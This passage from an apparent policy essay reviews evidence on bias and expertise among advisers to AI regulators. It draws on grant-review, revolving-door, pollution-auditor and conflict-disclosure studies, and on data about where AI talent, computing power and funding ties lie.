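The model implies a way to tell favouritism and knowledge apart. Favouritism raises the chances of every application close to the reviewer's work, while knowledge raises the chances of the good ones and lowers those of the bad ones. The table uses invented figures.

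| Reviewers | Chance that a weak application gets funded | Chance that a strong application gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| None close to the applicant's work | 10% | 30% |
| One close reviewer, biased but no better informed | 15% | 35% |
| One close reviewer, better informed but unbiased | 5% | 35% |
| One close reviewer, both biased and better informed | 10% | 40% |

Somebody who looked only at strong applications could not tell a biased reviewer from an informed one, because both raise the figure to 35%. The weak applications make the difference visible. In simplified form, Li estimates the equation

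chance of funding = a + bQ + cR + dRQ,

where Q is the application's quality and R measures whether a reviewer is close to the applicant's work. The coefficient c is the boost that close applications get regardless of quality, which Li interprets as bias. The coefficient d is the extra effect of quality on close applications, which she interprets as expertise. In the table's last row, with weak applications at Q = −1 and strong ones at Q = 1, c and d are both 5 percentage points.

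To use the equation, Li needed to know the quality of applications that the NIH had rejected. She could estimate it because the grants were for projects already well under way, and applicants often published the early results whether or not they got the money. For each application, she searched for papers that the same scientist published within a year of the committee meeting and whose wording matched the application's title. She then counted how often other scientists cited them. The papers appeared too soon for the grant to have paid for much of the work.

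Closeness was harder to separate from quality, because Li counted a reviewer as close if he or she had cited the applicant in the previous five years, and good scientists get more citations. Some committee members serve four-year terms and others come in for a particular meeting. The two groups have similar scientific records, but the long-serving members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of long-serving ones. These applicants should be about equally good on average, but some are close to more of the influential reviewers.

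Her data covered 93,558 applications between 1992 and 2005, about a quarter of which were funded. In the 2013 draft, each additional long-serving committee member close to an applicant's work raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality did. Close reviewers were biased in favour of work like their own, but they were also better at recognising good work. If committees had treated these applicants as though no influential member knew their field, the quality of NIH-funded research, judged by later papers and citations, would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

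The benefit went mainly to strong applications. In the top quarter by quality, one more close, long-serving reviewer raised the chance of funding by 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points in several versions of the calculation. In the bottom quarter, the estimated effect was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. In the last row of the invented table, bias and knowledge likewise cancel out for weak applications and reinforce each other for strong ones.

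The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. It also reports Li's worry that favouritism towards established fields may discourage newcomers, a harm that her measure, citations, would miss. Li also acknowledges that if scientists cite established researchers merely because they are established, citations will make biased decisions look justified, and she will have underestimated the bias.

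For AI, Li's result supports including people who know a system well as advisers, even if they are fond of the approach they helped to develop. It is much weaker evidence about shareholders, since her reviewers gained the satisfaction of seeing their own field funded, while an engineer's savings may depend on a release. Nearly all her reviewers were working scientists, so the result is also a reason for caution about academics. A professor who has spent ten years on one method of testing models will probably be good at judging tests of that kind but overrate their importance.

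### Which academics, and at what cost

Reviewers do not always favour work close to their own. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a research university. They assigned evaluators to proposals at random, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, so evaluators could not choose work they already liked. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports similar experimental evidence from a review with hidden identities, in which evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Perhaps specialists notice more faults, or perhaps Li's reviewers were loyal to people and schools whose names they could see. In either case, an engineer who has written a safety case will not necessarily be lenient when she reviews one.

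The quality of the evaluator also matters. In Italy, academics who want promotion at a public university must first qualify before a national committee of five professors. Officials draw the members by lot from a pool of volunteers. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, used the draw to compare committees whose members had stronger or weaker publication records. Because of the lottery, any difference in results is unlikely to come from stronger professors choosing better candidates to judge.

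Replacing an average committee member with one whose record was a standard deviation stronger lowered a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 37%. Makany and Zinovyeva tracked both successful and rejected candidates over the next decade. Candidates passed by the stronger committees received more citations than those passed by other committees, and the candidates they rejected received fewer than other committees' rejects. The stronger committees were therefore better at ranking candidates, since if they had only been stricter, their rejects should have done better than those of other committees.

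Stronger members also influenced their colleagues. Professors who by chance sat with more accomplished peers adopted stricter standards and wrote longer, more complex reports. Tentative evidence suggested that the first strong member made more difference than later ones. If the same is true of AI panels, one excellent outside researcher could improve a panel of engineers through more than her own vote. That is a large assumption, because the Italian professors all judged the same kind of evidence, whereas an outsider who has never seen a frontier company's internal tests may find it harder to set the standard for people who have.

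Serving on a committee reduced professors' publications over time by a total of about a fifth of a typical year's output. They also supervised fewer doctoral students, and the strongest researchers became especially reluctant to volunteer again. An AI regulator that relies on goodwill may find that the best academics serve only once. Payment, teaching relief or shorter terms could help, although advising on a few model releases would probably be less of a burden than the committee work studied, which involved two-year terms and hundreds of candidates to assess.

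### Officials who may leave for industry

Committee members' work ends with the meeting, but supervisors deal with the same companies for years. Many supervisors will later look for a better-paid job, and the companies they supervise are among the most likely employers. There are two opposing hypotheses about how this affects their work.

According to the leniency hypothesis, officials treat a company gently because it may later hire them. This requires no bargain, since they only have to avoid a reputation for being difficult. According to the skill hypothesis, companies and their law firms pay for people who understand the rules and have won hard cases, so officials who want those jobs have a reason to be thorough and tough. A long ban on industry jobs protects the public if the problem is leniency, but if employers reward skill, the ban removes a reason to work hard and makes recruitment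 more difficult.

DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tested the hypotheses on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They compared the lawyers' careers with the results of their civil cases about misleading company accounts. On the whole, the evidence favoured the skill hypothesis, because lawyers who later went to private firms had pursued their cases more aggressively. However, the study found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

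In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published CVs to track moves between American banking regulators and private employers. Moves in both directions were more common when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was slack instead. Lucca and colleagues argue that the pattern fits a version of the skill hypothesis in which banks pay for knowledge of complicated rules. But that would also give officials a reason to favour complicated rules. The evidence is also indirect, because staff flows across whole states cannot show whether a particular examiner spared a particular bank.

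Patent examiners provide the clearest evidence for leniency. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The additional patents were of lower quality, judged by later citations, which suggests that the examiners were lowering the standard rather than recognising good inventions from firms they knew well, as Li's reviewers recognised good research.

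These findings can all be true because the officials' jobs differ. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC hires a former SEC lawyer partly for her ability in court, where her record is public. The firm gains little if she lost a case years ago against a company that may never have been its client. A firm that hires a patent examiner, however, may already own patents he granted. Leniency is therefore more likely where the future employer benefits directly from the official's decisions and outsiders have trouble judging those decisions.

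AI supervision looks closer to patents in both respects. A few companies build frontier models, so the company under review will often be a possible employer, and a release decision may be worth a great deal to it. The tests behind the decision may remain confidential. But the same companies also employ people to find faults in their models, and a supervisor who found a serious flaw has shown that ability. Third-party evaluators, insurers and other governments may want the same skill. The skill hypothesis becomes more plausible for AI if these employers grow and regulators publish enough of their work for good testers to become known.

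None of these studies could assign careers at random, so people who later join industry may have been more ambitious, or more sympathetic to business, from the start. If so, a ban on later employment would change who applies for the job but not how any given official behaves. The studies also cover officials who leave for industry more than those who come from it. They therefore give little guidance on an engineer who joins a regulator from a frontier company and still owns its shares. AI regulators face this case from the beginning because they need her experience.

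### Estimating the bias in AI advice

Drug trials, scientific citations and court judgments are imperfect measures, but a supervisor that delays an AI model has no agreed measure of how dangerous the model was. Li argues that when nobody knows the value of an idea for years, expertise is more valuable but the truth is also easier to obscure. Both effects apply to AI supervision, so the balance between knowledge and favouritism could shift either way. Her finding that knowledge slightly outweighs favouritism transfers only if insiders' advantage in understanding AI systems is at least as large, relative to their bias, as it was among medical researchers.

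A regulator could try to measure the bias of its own advisers, but a clear answer would take years. Suppose that 60% of advisers without ties and 66% of advisers with ties favour a typical release, the same gap as in the earlier illustration of Lurie and colleagues' result. A simple comparison needs about 1,000 votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. If the regulator makes 20 decisions a year and consults ten advisers on each, half of them with ties, collecting those votes will take ten years, and by then the models, the companies and most of the advisers will have changed.

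Even that calculation depends on good records. Lurie and colleagues had to work from statements that officials read aloud, because the FDA refused their request for the members' disclosure forms. After 2002, those statements hardly ever named the competitor a member had a tie to. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording each adviser's ties, recommendation and reasons before it decides, then adding any later evidence about whether the safeguards worked. Outside researchers would need access to those records, at least after a delay, because a regulator that chose its own advisers has an interest in finding them unbiased.

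## What experiments show about paying checkers and disclosing interests

Companies choose which experts to pay, so records of past decisions cannot easily show whether the money changed anyone's advice. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign who has a conflict of interest or which rules apply. Researchers have tested two safeguards that an AI regulator might use. One stops companies from choosing and paying their own checkers, and the other requires advisers to disclose their conflicts.

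### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator can bar an auditor who files a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, since factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

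Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
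- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new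 system cut these false reports by about 80%.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm was less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the difference. These firms could measure pollution properly when they had a reason to. An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator gives even a competent evaluator a similar reason to be lenient.

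About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions. Those factories also faced the greatest risk of penalties, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it. By the same logic, honest tests of AI models will change little if companies know the regulator never delays a release.

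Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment at a higher fee, and repeat measurements together, so they cannot separate their effects. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and reported pollution rose sharply when it began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But this evidence only compares reports before and after the bonus, since no group continued under the other rules without it.

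Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could accept a higher fee without changing how they work. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. A regulator that pays AI evaluators from a central fund but never checks their results therefore cannot expect the same improvement.

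The engineering colleges' role is the closest these experiments come to adding academics to a system that relies on private specialists. The colleges needed the same equipment as the auditors, access to the factory and no business with its owner, but they did not need to know more than the auditors. A university team could likewise rerun some of an AI evaluator's tests if it had the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the same scoring method. This would work well for checking a count of how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but less well for checking a judgement that a safety case has overlooked a danger, because there is no instrument to settle a disagreement about that judgement.

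There are also few frontier models to test. If each job has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor with ten jobs has an 89% chance of at least one, but an AI evaluator with two jobs has a 36% chance. A regulator would therefore probably have to repeat part of every evaluation. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, so the regulator might have to keep evaluators with one company for several years. Their trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the people making the repeat visits might eventually collude with the auditors.

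### Telling people about a conflict

Disclosure is cheaper than a new system of payment. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. An official who knows that an engineer owns shares in a company can, in principle, allow for the engineer's bias. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure could make advice more biased and leave its recipient worse off.

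Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing for errors above $5.

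Some advisers were paid on the same terms as the estimator, so they wanted the estimate to be accurate. The others earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50. In half of these conflicted groups, the estimator saw an explanation of the adviser's pay in large type under the advice. Everyone went through six jars and was paid for one chosen at random.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
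|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. The gap between advice and estimates grew by only about $2.50, so estimators did not discount enough to make up for the increase. Cain gives two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their figures to offset an expected discount, much as the engineer does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) support both.

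The increase in estimators' errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold. Participants also tended to undervalue the jars, which was a problem because inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. The average jar held $18.16, almost exactly the average estimate under disclosure. Estimators who knew about the conflict were therefore about right on average, but they did worse because their individual guesses were further off.

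Cain's next experiment used the sale prices of four houses, which people could judge better. The 261 participants stayed in the same pairs for all four houses, so advisers had a reputation to protect. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 if it was secret and $255,000 if they had to disclose it. This time, disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly and in the right direction, but it still led advisers to exaggerate more.

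People discount advice too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once heard. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. The students' answers shifted towards the suggestion, and warning them that the person who made it was trying to mislead them made no significant difference. An official could guard against this by writing down her own estimate of the time needed for a repair before she hears the engineer's.

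Social pressure is another reason. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments showing that disclosure can lower trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people feel obliged to help an adviser whose interest they know. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), people worried that rejecting advice after a disclosure would look like an accusation of dishonesty. A supervisor who depends on an engineer's goodwill for the next review could easily have the same worry. The pressure should be weaker if the official who weighs the advice never meets the adviser.

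### When advisers can avoid the conflict

The advisers in the coin and house experiments could not give up their conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can. They first replicated the earlier result with 97 pairs from the Pittsburgh area. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while advisees saw only nine of the dots. The advisee earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right number. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

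Advice was 29 dots too high on average when the adviser's conflict of interest was not disclosed and 92 too high when it was. Advisees' estimates rose from 14 dots too high to 100 too high with disclosure, even though those who knew about the conflict reported less trust in the advice. A regulator therefore cannot assume that officials who say they distrust an adviser have stopped following her advice.

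In the second experiment, advisers could accept the conflict of interest or choose to earn $5 if the advisee was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict. When advisers had to disclose their choice, 33% accepted it, and the share of advisees who answered correctly rose from 14% to 35%. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose.

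| Alumni experiment | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Advisees who answered correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Disclosure helped by reducing the number of conflicted advisers, but it did not make the remaining ones more honest. In the alumni experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict overstated the number of dots by about 146 with mandatory disclosure and 144 without.

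Advisers also gave up little money by avoiding the conflict. In the second experiment, those who accepted it earned only $1.54 more on average than those who refused. An engineer might have to sell shares worth more than several years of a government salary, and may prefer to disclose them or turn down the post. Disclosure is more likely to change smaller choices, such as whether a professor takes a consulting contract while serving on a panel. But the participants were anonymous, and having to declare interests publicly under one's own name, as members of the EU's scientific panel on AI do, may deter people more strongly.

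Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as mandatory disclosure, but the researchers told advisees whenever an adviser had chosen to stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a game in which players tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news. The players receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. A regulator should therefore require every adviser to file a declaration, even those with no interests to declare, so that nobody mistakes silence for a lack of interests.

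### Penalties and professional norms

Disclosure does not always increase bias, even when advisers cannot avoid the conflict. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired advisers with investors who could refuse to invest, in which case the adviser earned nothing extra. In this setting, disclosure alone did not make advice more biased than secrecy did, but it did not reduce the bias enough. When investors knew about the conflict and could also pay to have the adviser punished for bad advice, the bias fell markedly and investors' estimates became more accurate.

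Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in the dispute because he helped to produce the original unfavourable result, but the objection is a good one in the case of AI. In Church and Kuang's experiment, investors could punish bad advice with certainty, but an AI supervisor can seldom prove that an engineer's optimism about a safeguard was dishonest, or even wrong. It could more easily punish a false declaration or a concealed test result, because documents can prove either.

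The adviser's profession matters too. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first and increase it when they think the norm is self-interest. Doctors have a long-established duty to patients, but an engineer on leave from an AI company may be unsure whether her client is the regulator, the public or her old team, so the regulator should tell her before she gives any advice.

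Reputation can sometimes replace disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another experiment with coin jars and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That condition is hard to meet in AI supervision, where few people have the relevant experience and outsiders may never learn whose advice was good.

Disclosure also has a drawback when the advice is sound. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 participants, on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. It found what it calls a "disclosure penalty". In AI supervision, this could lead officials to dismiss a shareholder's correct warning about a flawed test, so they need some way to check the warning itself.

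### Declaration, recusal, divestment and bans

If a supervisor wants advice from an engineer who owns shares in a company whose model is under review, it could use any of four safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it leaves in place | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | She reports the shares and still advises | The shares and any bias they cause | Direct, with mixed results |
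| Recusal | She keeps the shares but stays out of decisions about that company | Her stake in decisions about its competitors and in general rules | None |
| Divestment | She sells the shares and still advises | Old loyalties and hopes of a future job | Indirect |
| Ban | The regulator appoints nobody who owns such shares | Biases that have nothing to do with shares | None on excluding people |

Officials who receive a declaration of interests still have to decide what to do with it. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, wants policy to shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them, and recommends involving outside parties in disclosure. An ethics officer who receives the declaration could, for example, order a recusal, so that the panel doesn't have to guess how much to discount the engineer's advice.

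Recusal works when a conflict affects only a few decisions, but it works less well in frontier AI. A ruling on one company's model may help or hurt all of its competitors, so an engineer with shares in any of them would have little left to do if she stayed out of every such decision. If she sold her shares instead, the regulator could still use her knowledge, though shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Banning anyone with a conflict is the simplest rule to enforce, but it also excludes people who would have sold their shares.

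The coin experiment offers some indirect support for divestment, because the researchers randomly chose which advisers had a conflict of interest. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested values 82 cents above their private estimates, compared with $3.32 for those with an undisclosed conflict. However, selling shares removes a reason to mislead without adding a reward for accuracy. The Gujarat trial removed a reason to mislead and also rewarded accuracy. It banned one way of paying auditors but did not exclude any of them from the work.

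None of these experiments can show what a regulator loses by excluding insiders, because advisers with and without conflicts had the same information about the jars and dots, and auditors under both systems used the same methods. In AI supervision, an adviser without shares may also never have trained a frontier model. Li's study of medical grants did measure this kind of loss and found that it slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Participants in the coin, house and dot experiments also couldn't ask a second adviser, so the results don't show whether an academic's advice would have corrected the exaggeration that disclosure encouraged.

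## Where AI expertise sits and who pays for it

Barring advisers with company ties does a regulator little harm if plenty of equally able people have none, but in AI there may not be many such people. Companies build nearly all the leading models and own most of the computing power. Academics write most of the papers, but many of them take company money. No register lists the people competent to judge a frontier model, so any estimate of the supply of advisers has to rely on indirect measures, such as counts of models, graduates' first jobs and computer chips.

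### Models, papers and graduates

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 "notable" models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. Staff at the research organisation Epoch AI choose the models by hand for reasons such as record results, historical importance or many citations. The list therefore does not cover every model, but it is a fair guide to who has recently built a leading system.

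Published papers show nearly the opposite pattern. Excluding publications with no known affiliation, academics produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry produced 11.5%. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022, but only six in 2024. Companies have also become more secretive about their models, and withheld the training code for most of their notable ones in 2025. Academics can therefore know the published research well without knowing how the newest models were made.

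Model-building became concentrated in companies fairly recently. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry still dominates model-building, but the trend in first jobs has reversed, according to Stanford HAI's figures for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada.

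| First job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |

Industry's share of these jobs fell from 77% to 65%, or to about 63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. Nearly all of the extra graduates went to universities. This is good news for a regulator that wants academic advisers, but the benefit will take time because new PhD graduates are seldom ready to challenge a company's safety case. The figures also leave out later job changes, including senior professors' moves to companies. Governments in two large countries together recruited nine of these graduates in a year.

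Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. She may be right, but she gives no count. Figures on who trains models can't settle the question, because testing a model takes different skills from training one.

### Computing power

Estimates of who controls AI computing power vary with what they count. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that companies owned about 40% of the total performance in their dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, with governments and universities owning the rest. They included only systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's best system when they began operating, which excludes most university clusters. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity, though they think the overall split is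 broadly representative. The performance of the best company systems multiplied by 2.7 each year and that of the best public systems by 1.9, so the ratio between them grew by about 40% a year.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Owners often rent their chips to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. So Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each company uses, in units equal to one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they were using a little over a third of the world total, which Stanford HAI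 puts at 17.1 million. The estimates are rough, and the range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million.

Frontier developers leave a lot of computing power for others, and a government with money could rent some. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies could take a much larger share within a few years, which would make renting harder.

Most academics have very little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, the chips that train and run AI models. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs are enough for a career in the field. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models also used a median of four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. But a researcher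 who works with four GPUs may never have seen the problems that arise when training a model on 100,000 of them.

### Pay

Pay affects who will take a permanent post. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator and uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer, without breaking the figure down into salary and shares. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares. The maximum salary that year on the General Schedule, the American government's standard pay scale, was $195,200. The British AI Security Institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to £145,000, and the European AI Office has hired technology specialists as contract staff on the EU's fixed pay scales.

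These figures mix salaries with total pay and senior jobs with ordinary ones, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, Thomas's benchmark is about five times the federal ceiling. American agencies can pay some specialists more than the General Schedule allows, but Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million.

The main obstacle is that voters and other civil servants may object to paying officials several times what a minister earns. Affordability is a smaller problem, since ten engineers at Thomas's rate would cost $10 million a year, about 0.02% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026.

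The pay gap matters much less for part-time advice. A professor on an advisory panel keeps her university salary, and the regulator pays only for the days she works for it. If she moved to a government post, she might also lose less pay than a company engineer would. On cost alone, academics are easier to recruit, provided they are actually independent.

### How many academics have company ties

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how many AI academics have received money from "Big Tech". Abdalla and Abdalla searched public sources, such as CVs and personal websites, for the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could establish had received Big Tech money.

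The study's definition of Big Tech covers 14 companies, chosen after discussions and a vote with outsiders. The list includes OpenAI, Google and Facebook, but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist. It also includes Samsung, Uber and IBM, so many of the ties counted are with companies that no frontier regulator would supervise. The count also depends on what professors choose to disclose about their funding. Those who list their funders may have more company money than their colleagues, if they are proud of it, or less, if the others are hiding it. The study records only whether a professor has a tie, so a small award counts the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. Its four universities are rich and have close links to the industry, which makes them a poor guide to other universities.

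Newer studies count papers instead of people and get lower figures.

| Study | What it counted | Share with a company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | AI faculty at four universities whose funding was known | More than half |
| *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) | Peer-reviewed papers on language processing | About a third |
| Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | Papers at ten top AI conferences, 2018–2022 | 10% |

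Gnewuch and colleagues get the lowest figure largely because they count only funding that a paper acknowledges. A paper by a Google employee with no outside grant would not be counted. They treat their figure as a lower bound. The yearly share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data.

The share of researchers with ties could also be well below the one-third share of papers. If one author's tie is enough to put a paper in the count, and papers have five authors whose ties are unrelated, only about 8% of authors need a tie for a third of papers to have one. People with ties tend to write together, so the true share of authors is probably higher than 8%. A regulator looking for academics without ties may still have more choice than the figures for papers suggest.

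Excluding everyone with company funding would still remove many prominent people. Gnewuch and colleagues found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with only public or charitable funding and 2% of those with no declared funding. At those rates, company-funded work made up a tenth of the papers but about 30% of the highly cited ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and companies presumably pick researchers who are already successful. But Makany and Zinovyeva's Italian study found that stronger researchers made better committee members, so excluding company-funded researchers could weaken advisory committees.

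### Ties that a funding statement can miss

Disclosure in AI research is inconsistent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers with technology-company funding regularly fail to declare it, even though Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people the company has funded. In several cases, academics who had received substantial money from a company edited or reviewed research relevant to that company. Other researchers disclosed company funding but then stated that they had no competing interests. The paper speculates that they thought such ties were too ordinary to matter. If that is right, a regulator will get better declarations by asking advisers about specific payments than by asking whether they have a conflict.

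Some academics have a second job or a company of their own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an earlier AI policy proposal by 17 authors and found that five had company ties that the proposal did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded start-ups, including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. *Pitfalls* argues against letting demands for evidence delay regulation, which was a motive for finding fault with this proposal. But the finding is easy to check, and a regulator might take a proposal like this for independent academic advice. A founder's shares may be worth far more to her than any research grant, and a disclosure form that covers only salaries and grants would miss them.

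Companies can also help researchers without paying them, by providing free computing time or early access to a model. A researcher who needs both for her next paper has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Hatheway notes that the evaluator METR receives computing credits from the developers it works with, and that organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access to models. She argues that dependence on corporate partners shapes which questions academics ask.

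Charitable donors can have a financial interest in AI companies too. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and finances AI safety research elsewhere. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round and is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. A researcher with a grant from either man could truthfully say that no AI company pays her. It is hard to predict how such a grant would influence her, because the donor may want strict rules for frontier AI and also own part of a company that would have to follow them. Regulators could ask advisers to name their main funders and any large stakes those funders hold in AI companies.

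### Whether the money changes findings

Counting academics' ties to industry cannot show whether funded and unfunded academics reach different conclusions on the same question. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research* takes no position on whether these ties are harmful. It cites research from other fields in which industry funding was associated with higher output up to a point, beyond which the benefit disappeared.

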